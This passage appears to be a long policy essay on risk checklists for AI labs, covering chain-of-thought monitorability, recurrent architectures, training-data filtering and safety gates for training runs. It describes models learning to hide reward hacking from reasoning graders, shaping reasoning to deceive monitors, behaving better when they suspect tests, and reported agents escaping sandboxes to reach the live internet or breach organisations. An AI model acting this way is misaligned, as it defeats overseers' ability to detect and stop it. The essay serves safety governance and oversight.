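If a benchmark's scores correlate strongly with capability, a lab choosing projects has reason to ask whether the next model would score higher anyway. The underlying harm may still be important. A medical chatbot that recommends wrong doses is dangerous even if a more capable successor will make fewer such mistakes, because patients may use the current one for another year. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety, since scores assigned by coin toss would also have almost no correlation with capability.

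### Research that needs capable models

Some safety researchers object that they can't study certain long-term problems, such as how to supervise a system that reasons better than they do, without first advancing capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are already plenty of important, neglected and tractable problems to work on. Researchers can leave the advances to the rest of the field and use the resulting models later.

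The reply is convincing for a university group but weaker for a company that builds the most capable models, because such a company is a large part of "the rest of the field". However, a safety team at a leading lab can usually experiment on a model that colleagues have already trained for other reasons, and its project then adds to capability only through what the experiments reveal. The useful question for a checklist is therefore whether the project needs a model more capable than any the lab already has.

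Hendrycks and Mazeika also consider a more ambitious objection, that a team with good intentions should race ahead and build powerful AI before less careful competitors do. They doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead. Even if it could, they see no reason to assume that racing would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety.

### Projects that aim at capability

Most projects at an AI lab aim to make models more capable, and the x-risk sheet fits them badly. A team that wants to make training 20% faster would have to answer question 1, on how the work reduces existential risk, by saying that it doesn't. The team would also tick several of the boxes on capability, but so would a team that wants to teach models to run a company unsupervised. Their answers wouldn't distinguish the two projects, although the risks differ greatly.

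The checklist is also designed for papers, which report finished results, but a lab has to choose a project before it has any. At that point, nobody knows whether the findings will be fragile or how much capability a method will add. The team can get a first estimate from a pilot run on a small model or from published results of similar methods. It should answer the checklist's questions again when it asks for more resources, because by then it will have measurements.

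A lab could combine the most useful parts of the sheet with questions that also suit capability projects.

| Question | Evidence | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Did the pilot run raise any general capability score by more than the limit set by the lab? | Scores with and without the method | If yes, someone outside the team decides whether to continue |
| If this is a safety project, is the gain in safety larger than the gain in capability would predict? | Both scores, and the same scores for existing models | If no, the lab counts it as a capability project in its budget |
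| Does the project need a model more capable than any the lab already has? | The project plan and a list of existing models | If yes, the team first looks for a version that works on an existing model |
| Could the result help with a task that the lab's safety framework lists as dangerous? | The framework and the opinion of a specialist in that field | If yes, the specialist approves the plan before work starts |
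| Would the lab's present safeguards fail on a model with the new ability? | A trial of the safeguards on an early version | If yes or unknown, the lab funds work on safeguards alongside the project |

Under the second rule, the project can still go ahead but no longer counts towards the lab's spending on safety, which makes safetywashing less attractive. The rule may be unfair to early-stage safety work that has no agreed metric yet, and to projects that may never produce a score, such as those on competition between labs or on safety culture. A reviewer should therefore be able to make exceptions and record the reason.

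The fourth question will miss dangers that no safety framework lists. It also requires guessing what a finished method could do, which specialists may overestimate or underestimate. These are reasons to keep an open-ended question on the form, like the devil's advocate question in the x-risk sheet.

### Researchers who assess their own work

Hendrycks and Mazeika's completed sheets show how much discretion researchers have when filling them in. At least two of the five papers are their own. In one, they tested whether AI agents behave morally in text-based adventure games. They disclose on the sheet that they modified a software library to make a language model run more efficiently, and that this contributes to capabilities research. Question 12 lists efficiency as one of its general goals, but they leave the box empty because the modification was minor and other tools already gave similar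 speed-ups.

In their other paper, on anomaly detection, they mention that the work could contribute to techniques by which models choose what to learn from, but they leave the same box empty because little such crossover had occurred. On the sheet for adversarial training, they note that other researchers had used the technique to improve language models, but they call this a one-off that was not part of the paper. All three decisions are defensible, but in each case the people who noticed a possible externality also decided that it didn't count.

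Companies have the same problem when they assess themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on AI systems that automate research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the survey's framing and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

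Stanford University gives the final say to people outside the project. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a board that examines how a proposed project could affect society. Researchers applying to a participating grant programme receive no money until they complete the review. The process is iterative, so the board can discuss changes with applicants.

The board fills a gap left by institutional review boards, the ethics committees at American universities that protect people who take part in experiments. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein explains that these committees' rules explicitly exclude long-range effects on society. An AI project may not need their approval, but it nearly always needs funding, so he and his colleagues made funding depend on the review. Stanford's review also happens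 while researchers can still change the project, which gives it an advantage over the impact statements that some conferences require.

Early results were encouraging, but the evidence is modest. According to The Stanford Daily, the board asked the researchers behind 16 grants to go through further rounds of discussion. All of them said they would do so voluntarily in future, and 67% of them said the process had influenced the design of their research. No whole number of grants out of 16 comes to 67%, so the percentage must refer to a different number of respondents. The researchers also judged the influence themselves, and may have hesitated to criticise a board whose approval they would need for their next grant. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many would have changed their plans anyway, or whether the changes made any harm less likely.

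The review has at least proved practical. Waeiss, Huang and colleagues drew on five years of running it as a condition for grants from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI when they recommended that the US National Science Foundation promote similar reflection in its own grantmaking. Their response (Stanford HAI, 2024) also describes administrative challenges and changes to the process since 2020.

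A company could copy the gate more easily than the board's independence. Stanford's board has no stake in whether a particular project succeeds, whereas everyone at an AI lab, including its risk team, benefits if the lab's models sell. The lab could reduce this problem by including outsiders on its review board, or by having the board report to the company's directors instead of the head of research.

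### When AI systems do much of the research

All these forms rely on a person choosing the project and knowing what it involves, but AI systems now do much of the work at some labs. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, ranging from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

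Anthropic rated 26% of its AI R&D at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas it measured had reached full autonomy.

These figures are rough. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that labs have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. A model might, for instance, overrate another model's contribution. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes, because people may still do the slowest and most important parts.

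METR examined internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. In extracts quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR writes that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI, mainly as an assistant to researchers.

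The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a more dramatic estimate from staff. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures measure different things, since someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But a checklist that relied on researchers' own estimates of how much a tool speeds up their work could be wrong by a large factor.

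METR's investigation is also an example of safety work that could advance capabilities as a side effect. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted this made METR's work harder to check. He also called the information commercially sensitive, so an outsider can't tell how much of the redaction was for safety.

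At AL4, a person still writes the high-level prompt and can fill in the form before the work starts, but projects change along the way. According to a gentic.news summary of Anthropic's research, the best model's choice of the next step in research sessions beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Such results give researchers good reason to let the model choose more often. A project that began as a test of a safeguard could then turn, through a series of sensible steps, into a project on general reasoning without anyone filling in a form for the new work. According to the same summary, choosing which problems matter was still a human strength. At AL5, an AI system would identify the problem as well, so no person would be present when the form is due.

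An AI system could fill in the form instead. It may know the project's details better than its supervisor does, and it can run the two measurements. But it can write a fluent answer to any open question in seconds, so a well-written paragraph no longer suggests that anybody has thought about the risk. Answers with evidence a reviewer can check, such as test scores or a search of the code, lose much less of their value. A different model from the one that did the work could check the form for errors first, but a person should still sign it and be responsible for it.

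Human attention is the limiting factor. About 30,000 AI agents were running at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity for further review each week, and only about 50 of these went to people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck. If every choice an agent makes required a form, most of the forms would therefore go unread.

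A lab could tie the form to computing power, much as Stanford tied its review to grants. Every substantial experiment needs time on specialised chips. The system that allocates this time could require a completed form for requests above a certain size, and a new form whenever a project's purpose changed. This would apply even when an AI agent had the idea. Researchers or agents could avoid the limit by splitting an experiment into many small ones, so the lab would have to add up requests that serve the same purpose. Projects that need little computing power would also not require a form, including some of the cleverest improvements in training methods.

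With such a gate, the lab could also add up the computing power for safety and for capability across all its project forms and see what balance its choices produce. Anthropic has reported similar figures for one week of July 2026, when safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI R&D and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven R&D. It cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of a lab's focus on safety, because safety research can take a lot of people's time while needing fewer chips than training a leading model.

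## Choosing an architecture and a training method

Engineers can usually tell within days whether a new architecture or training method makes a model faster, cheaper or more capable. Koessler and Schuett want labs to weigh that gain against the increase in risk, which takes much longer to become clear. A lab can assess part of that risk early by measuring monitorability, how reliably an observer can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. A design that lowers monitorability makes the lab less likely to notice if the model behaves worse, though it doesn't necessarily cause worse behaviour.

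How well a lab can monitor a model depends partly on whether the model reasons in readable text and whether training rewards depend on that text. A lab can also limit what a model knows by filtering dangerous material out of its training data.

### Readable text or hidden states

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers at around 100 in the most advanced models. Each pass produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. If a problem needs more steps than one pass allows, the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back on the next pass. These notes are its chain of thought. Developers adopted chain of thought to make models more capable, but it also lets people, or a second AI model acting as a monitor, read some of the reasoning.

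*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful information in a model's chain of thought. The first is necessity. In a transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text, so any sufficiently long chain of steps has to pass through it. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Necessity is the safer basis for monitoring, since a model might stop writing out optional reasoning once it detects that it is being monitored. Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning, the text may contain only the harmless part.

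A recurrent, or looped, design reduces a model's need to write out its reasoning. Before writing the next token, the model sends its internal state, a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably, through some of the layers again. It can then take more steps between tokens, and may need fewer tokens to reach an answer.

This choice became controversial in September 2026, when The Information, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026), drew attention to a looping architecture in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains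 of thought interpretable, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka objects that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress visible reasoning. It adds computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, and a larger model would have the same effect. His objection is a good reason for a checklist to ask how many steps in a row the model can take without writing anything readable, rather than only whether the design contains loops. Researchers call this number opaque serial depth, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to compute it. As a rough example, a hypothetical model with 100 layers that runs 50 of them four times has a depth of 250 layers instead of 100, the same as a 250-layer model without loops.

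How much depth Astra gained is in dispute. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum analysis, argues that the depth is bounded because extra loops eventually stop helping, and that OpenAI has probably set the limit lower still. It still calls the design a step towards more opaque reasoning. The post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a small test in which models had to track a variable through a series of simple sums without writing anything down. At a 50% success rate, Astra could complete series about four times as long as those completed by GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model. The post acknowledges that this result proves nothing by itself. A model might do better because it loops, is larger or was trained differently, and an outside test can't show which of these is the cause.

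### Rewards that depend on the reasoning

Labs use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. A model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned rewards more frequent. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the result. A lab can also have a grader read the chain of thought and reward reasoning that is short, valid or free of offensive content.

Penalising a model for bad reasoning may teach it to hide its misbehaviour. The penalty seems sensible because models that misbehave often write about it openly. Korbak and colleagues' examples include "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Suppose a model learns to write software, and its reward depends on whether its program passes a set of tests. If the model writes that it will fake the expected output, a grader deducts points. The model can now earn the full reward by solving the task honestly or by faking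 the output without mentioning it. If the honest solution is harder to find, training may favour the silent fake. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, and the team may conclude that the penalty worked.

Korbak and colleagues warn that direct training on the chain of thought may make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions. They cite experiments that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025.

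Removing the grader's access to the reasoning doesn't remove all of the pressure. Korbak and colleagues describe several indirect routes:

- The same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, often produce both the reasoning and the answer. Training the answers to look good can therefore change the reasoning too.
- People who rate answers may see the reasoning and be influenced by it, and their ratings may later train an automated grader that never sees it.
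- A team may use the monitor to find tasks on which models cheat, and repair those tasks before the next training run. The cheating that remains is then the kind that the monitor missed.

The last route is awkward because repairing faulty tasks is good practice. A lab should keep repairing them, but should occasionally test the monitor on violations it has staged, to learn how many the monitor misses.

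Korbak and colleagues don't recommend a complete ban on training the reasoning. Such training might teach models to reason more safely, or help to supervise tasks whose results are hard to check. They think a lab could justifiably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The lab would need evidence of the improvement that doesn't come from the chain of thought, because it could otherwise mistake better-looking reasoning for better behaviour.

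### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had done better on tests of alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the monitorability tests. Astra performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor saw Astra's reasoning, its actions and outputs, or both. The score combined the share of real cases the monitor detected with the share of harmless cases it cleared, because a monitor could detect every real case by flagging everything.

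Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor read only the reasoning, and usually when it saw everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions, but part of that gain did not come from better behaviour. In one test, both models secretly leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence that the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but persisted in others. A lab should make the comparison both at equal length and at normal settings, because the first helps explain a decline and the second is closer to what customers will use.

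OpenAI also measured how well models can control their chain of thought by giving them problems with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra's higher rate is a bad sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to deceive a monitor. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. The danger may therefore be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without writing its reasoning down, but there are now many more of these. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

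OpenAI is still investigating why controllability increased. It is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture aren't responsible and "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the chain of thought. Outsiders can't verify either statement, and the second doesn't exclude the indirect routes. But if both are true, a lab could have asked about loops and graders, received reassuring answers, and still ended up with a less monitorable model. A checklist therefore needs to include measuring monitorability as well as asking about its known causes. The lab should also repeat the measurement during training, because Astra's controllability rose over the course of reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers could go back to an earlier saved version if monitorability falls partway through.

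OpenAI released Astra because it judged that better alignment outweighed the decline. It had Astra and Sol redo the last turn of 54,218 tasks from its own staff's coding work, with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. A model may behave better than usual when it suspects a test. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, though this check would miss any suspicions the models didn't write down.

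### A worked comparison of two designs

In an invented example, a lab has to choose between designs A and B. B costs 12% less to run, but a monitor catches only 60% of staged violations in B, compared with 90% in A. The rise in missed violations, from 10% to 40%, is more informative than the one-third drop in the detection rate.

If a model attempts *V* violations in a year and the monitor catches a share *r* of them, the number missed is

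*V*(1 − *r*).

Suppose A costs $100 million a year to run, and either design would attempt 200 violations.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $100 million | $88 million |
| Violations caught | 180 | 120 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 80 |

B saves $12 million and lets through 60 more violations, so the lab saves $200,000 for each additional miss. The lab probably can't say what an average missed violation costs, but it may be able to say whether it costs more or less than $200,000. A deleted test file costs much less. If a violation could expose customers' data or copy the model's weights to an outside server, B isn't worth the savings.

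B might also attempt fewer violations than A. For the monitor to miss no more of them than it does with A, B would have to attempt at most a quarter as many, or 50 a year. Counting the monitor's flags is a poor way to check this. Suppose A produces 180 flags a year and B produces 90, with no false alarms. If the monitor catches only 60% of B's violations, those 90 flags imply 150 violations, of which it missed 60. B would appear to misbehave half as often as A, but the monitor would miss three times as many violations.

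The same caution applies to the flags in OpenAI's simulation, although the correction there may be much smaller because the monitor for Astra also has access to the model's actions.

The lab could instead spend part of the savings on a second monitor. To bring B back to 10%, the second monitor would have to catch three quarters of the violations the first one misses. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought will tend to miss the same violations, so the second should use other evidence, such as the model's actions or internal activity. The lab also has to keep false alarms equal when it compares designs, since a monitor can catch more violations just by flagging more. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms are less of a problem when the lab can cheaply ask the model for another answer.

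A lab could turn this comparison into a rule that a team needs review by someone outside the team before adopting any option that raises the share of missed violations more than a set limit above a fixed baseline. B would far exceed a limit of five percentage points. The reviewer could still approve B if another safeguard brought the share of missed violations back within the limit. The reviewer could also approve it if its violation rate were low enough to offset the extra misses, provided that the lab had measured that rate without relying on the chain of thought.

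### Filtering dangerous material from the training data

Developers commonly train a model on a large amount of text and later teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge remains in the model, and anyone who can alter its weights may be able to recover it with a little extra training, or fine-tuning. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards.

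Researchers tested whether it helps to leave knowledge of biological threats out of the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filter first searched each document for terms connected with biological threats. About 92% of documents in the main collection contained fewer than two such terms and were kept. A small AI classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove, which took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more such terms.

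To measure dangerous knowledge safely, the researchers used a public test whose questions are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. The test was flawed because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran another version in which the model doesn't see the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

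More importantly, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning on the filtered topics as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of this text, which took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. Even harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text quickly disabled "circuit breaking", a technique that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

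Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

A model with a search engine could find such information by itself, but O'Brien and colleagues note that it would offer limited help, since a person could use the same search engine. That argument is good for a fact on a single page but weaker if the model can combine scattered facts into a plan, which their questions didn't test. Their models were also small, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained.

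Filtering can also remove useful knowledge, and the researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little. They suggest that a company with private weights could give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, a version of the model with access to a database of the sensitive material. A company that publishes its weights doesn't have this option. It also can't recall the copies if the filter missed something, so it has more reason to test the filter thoroughly before release.

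### The checklist

The following questions cover all three choices. They concern a model's design and training, and don't replace the approval that a large training run needs.

| Question | Evidence | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do more reasoning without readable text than the lab's current model? | Opaque serial depth of both designs, and scores on tasks with written reasoning switched off | If yes, test monitorability on a small version before training the full model |
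| Does any reward depend on the chain of thought, directly or through people who see it? | A list of all graders and raters, and what each of them sees | If yes, remove the dependence or get approval from a reviewer outside the team |
| Does a monitor miss more staged violations than it did with the baseline model? | The same violations and false-alarm rate for both, at normal settings and at equal reasoning length | If the increase exceeds the limit, do not adopt the option without review |
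| Does the training data contain material on dangers listed in the lab's safety framework? | The filter's records, and a specialist's check of a sample that passed | If yes, filter it out or record why the model needs it |
| Could users, or the model's own tools, supply the filtered material? | The product plan, and a test with the material in the prompt | If yes, do not rely on the filter alone |

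The team should answer the first, second and fourth questions before training starts, because changing the architecture or the data afterwards can mean training the model again. Koessler and Schuett recommend assessing risks even before smaller training runs. At that stage, a lab can get a first estimate for the third question with little effort by using the method in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). An ordinary language model rates samples of reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps that lead to the answer). These ratings are only proxies. A design that scores well should still go through the test with staged violations, because a model can write clear and complete reasoning on ordinary tasks and still leave out the sentence that would reveal a violation.

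The test can mislead if the staged violations are easier to spot than real ones. A lab could ask a separate team to make the staged violations as hard to detect as possible and to write new ones from time to time. If engineers choose designs by their scores on the same set of violations for several years, they may end up with models that are monitorable only on that set.

### Small losses and competitors

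A fall from 90% to 60% is easy to notice when it happens all at once. The same fall could come from six changes that each lower the figure by five percentage points, such as a few more loops, a penalty for long reasoning or a new grader. If the team compared each version only with the previous one, every change would pass a five-point limit, so the decision rule uses a fixed baseline. Someone senior should have to approve any change to the baseline, and the checklist should show the total decline since it was set.

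Small losses are also hard to measure. With 50 staged violations per design, a fall from 90% to 60% stands out, but a fall from 90% to 85% could easily be chance. A lab would need almost 700 violations per design for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller fall at the usual significance level. It could pool results from several versions, or run a large test once or twice a year and small ones in between.

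OpenAI has said that it will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it gave no figure for that limit. A vague limit is easy to move when a promising model is almost finished, so a lab should write down a number before it knows the results.

The pressure to move it may come from outside the lab. A competitor that chose B could serve about 14% more customers for the same money than a lab that chose A. If the careful lab loses customers, investors and eventually staff, its restraint may protect very few people. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна reported in *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been discussing techniques like the one reportedly used in Astra. The safety writer Zvi Mowshowitz called for legislation to stop labs from racing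 one another in this direction.

Without such a law, labs can at least disclose their choices. Redwood Research proposes that they report how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning. Korbak and colleagues want them to publish monitorability results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, and to explain there why they chose a less monitorable design. Customers and regulators could then see when a lower price comes with weaker oversight. But a lab that reports large savings from a looped design gives its competitors a reason to copy the design. It can reduce this risk by publishing the depth and the monitor's results but not the savings or the technical details.

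## Starting a training run, testing, internal use and release

Koessler and Schuett's five examples leave out four of the most important decisions about a model: whether to start training it, test it, let staff use it, and release it. In 2023 these decisions were too rare and too large for a checklist, and other techniques in the same paper suit them better. One is bow tie analysis, in which a group draws the causes of an undesired event on the left, its consequences on the right, and between them the controls that should prevent the event or limit the damage.

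Some of these decisions have since become more frequent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes this to advances in reasoning, which let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Every new version needs testing, and in 2026 several labs found that testing can itself cause harm.

### Harm before release

METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured. The breaches went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls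 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions similar incidents at Meta.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. The agent was supposed to find information about a person, but its search tool returned unrelated results. It found a gap in the restrictions, reached a public chatbot and sent it a series of questions, four of which asked for ways to get wider access to the web. The training already penalised such behaviour correctly, but that had not been enough to prevent it.

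These incidents happened during training or testing, so a review just before release would have come too late. They were not isolated cases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

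### Recorded and verified answers

If the team's checklist before the September run had included the question "Is the environment offline?", an engineer could have answered "yes" in good faith, because the agent's search tool used a stored copy of the web and the network blocked direct requests to outside sites. OpenAI had relied on the same belief: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet."

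Even a quick test might have confirmed the wrong answer. An employee who tried to open a website from inside the environment would have failed, as the agent did at first, and would have recorded that the environment was offline, because the gap was somewhere less obvious. A checklist should therefore distinguish between a recorded answer, which someone believes, and a verified answer, which has survived a serious attempt to prove it wrong.

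OpenAI made such an attempt before it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in widely used compression software. OpenAI fixed the flaws, but their discovery suggests that "yes" would still have been the wrong answer after the original gap was closed.

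It is hard to say how much testing is enough. In an invented example, agents try 3,000 times to escape from an environment and fail every time. The usual 95% upper limit on the chance that any one attempt succeeds is about 0.1%. If the model makes 10,000 attempts during a long training run, that limit allows an average of up to ten successes. Testers therefore have to try at least as hard as the model will. They should also repeat the test with later versions, which may find routes that earlier ones missed.

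A bow tie diagram of the September incident would have "agent reaches the live internet" in the middle. The left side would show the controls that should have prevented this, and the right side would show monitoring, an automatic stop and a person who can stop the run by hand. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic stop failed, and staff were then unsure whether they were supposed to stop the run. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

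A team could in good faith give the wrong answer to the question "Will the run stop automatically if the model gets out?" It should support its answer with a drill, in which someone triggers a false alarm without warning and measures how long the run continues. The drill also shows whether the person on duty knows that they may stop an expensive run without asking anyone.

Even after an outside check, a lab's claim to have fixed a problem can remain unverified. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

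### The gates that OpenAI added

OpenAI changed its rules in several steps. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company's explanation that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes two time limits that OpenAI introduced with the pause. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models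 at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a good decision rule because uncertainty leads to a pause. Staff don't have to prove that something is wrong, which could take days. In September, the alert came well within its limit, but the pause took about five times as long as the rule would allow. The rule depends on people making an unpopular decision quickly, so they need practice as well as a deadline.

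Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute (the computing power for running models) used by the work that OpenAI monitors. The increase is smaller as a share of the lab's total computing power. If the monitored work hypothetically used 30% of that total, monitoring would add 6%. That is still a considerable burden for a lab whose competitors may not monitor as closely.

On 28 September, OpenAI went further and proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI already used the term "safety case" for its existing runs, as its September statement about the live internet shows, so the proposal is a plan to make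 such documents more rigorous.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the proposed safeguards. Developers would review training data, keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, and limit how often a model may recognise that it is in a test. They would also use versions of the model saved during training to attack their own test environments, including every service the model could access. They would keep records of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter.

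The guidelines also cover who approves a run. thezvi names the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist, and would like the board and technical staff to be able to veto a run too. Before approval, staff would hold "pre-mortems", in which they imagine the run has gone badly and explain why. Unlike a form with only yes/no questions, this gives people who have doubts a reason to voice them.

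OpenAI made stopping a run easier in November with a system called Control Room. It blocks a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). Research projects no longer have to build their own stop mechanisms. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research runs stop too, so a fault delays research instead of leaving a run that nobody can stop.

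OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes three stages that a model passes through: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that during internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, blocking safeguards and live monitoring.

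The review before internal use is especially important because the lab is about to remove much of the model's containment, even though the public hasn't seen the model yet. Good behavior in the research stage is also weak evidence that the model will behave well in internal use, because without internet access it had fewer opportunities to behave badly.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

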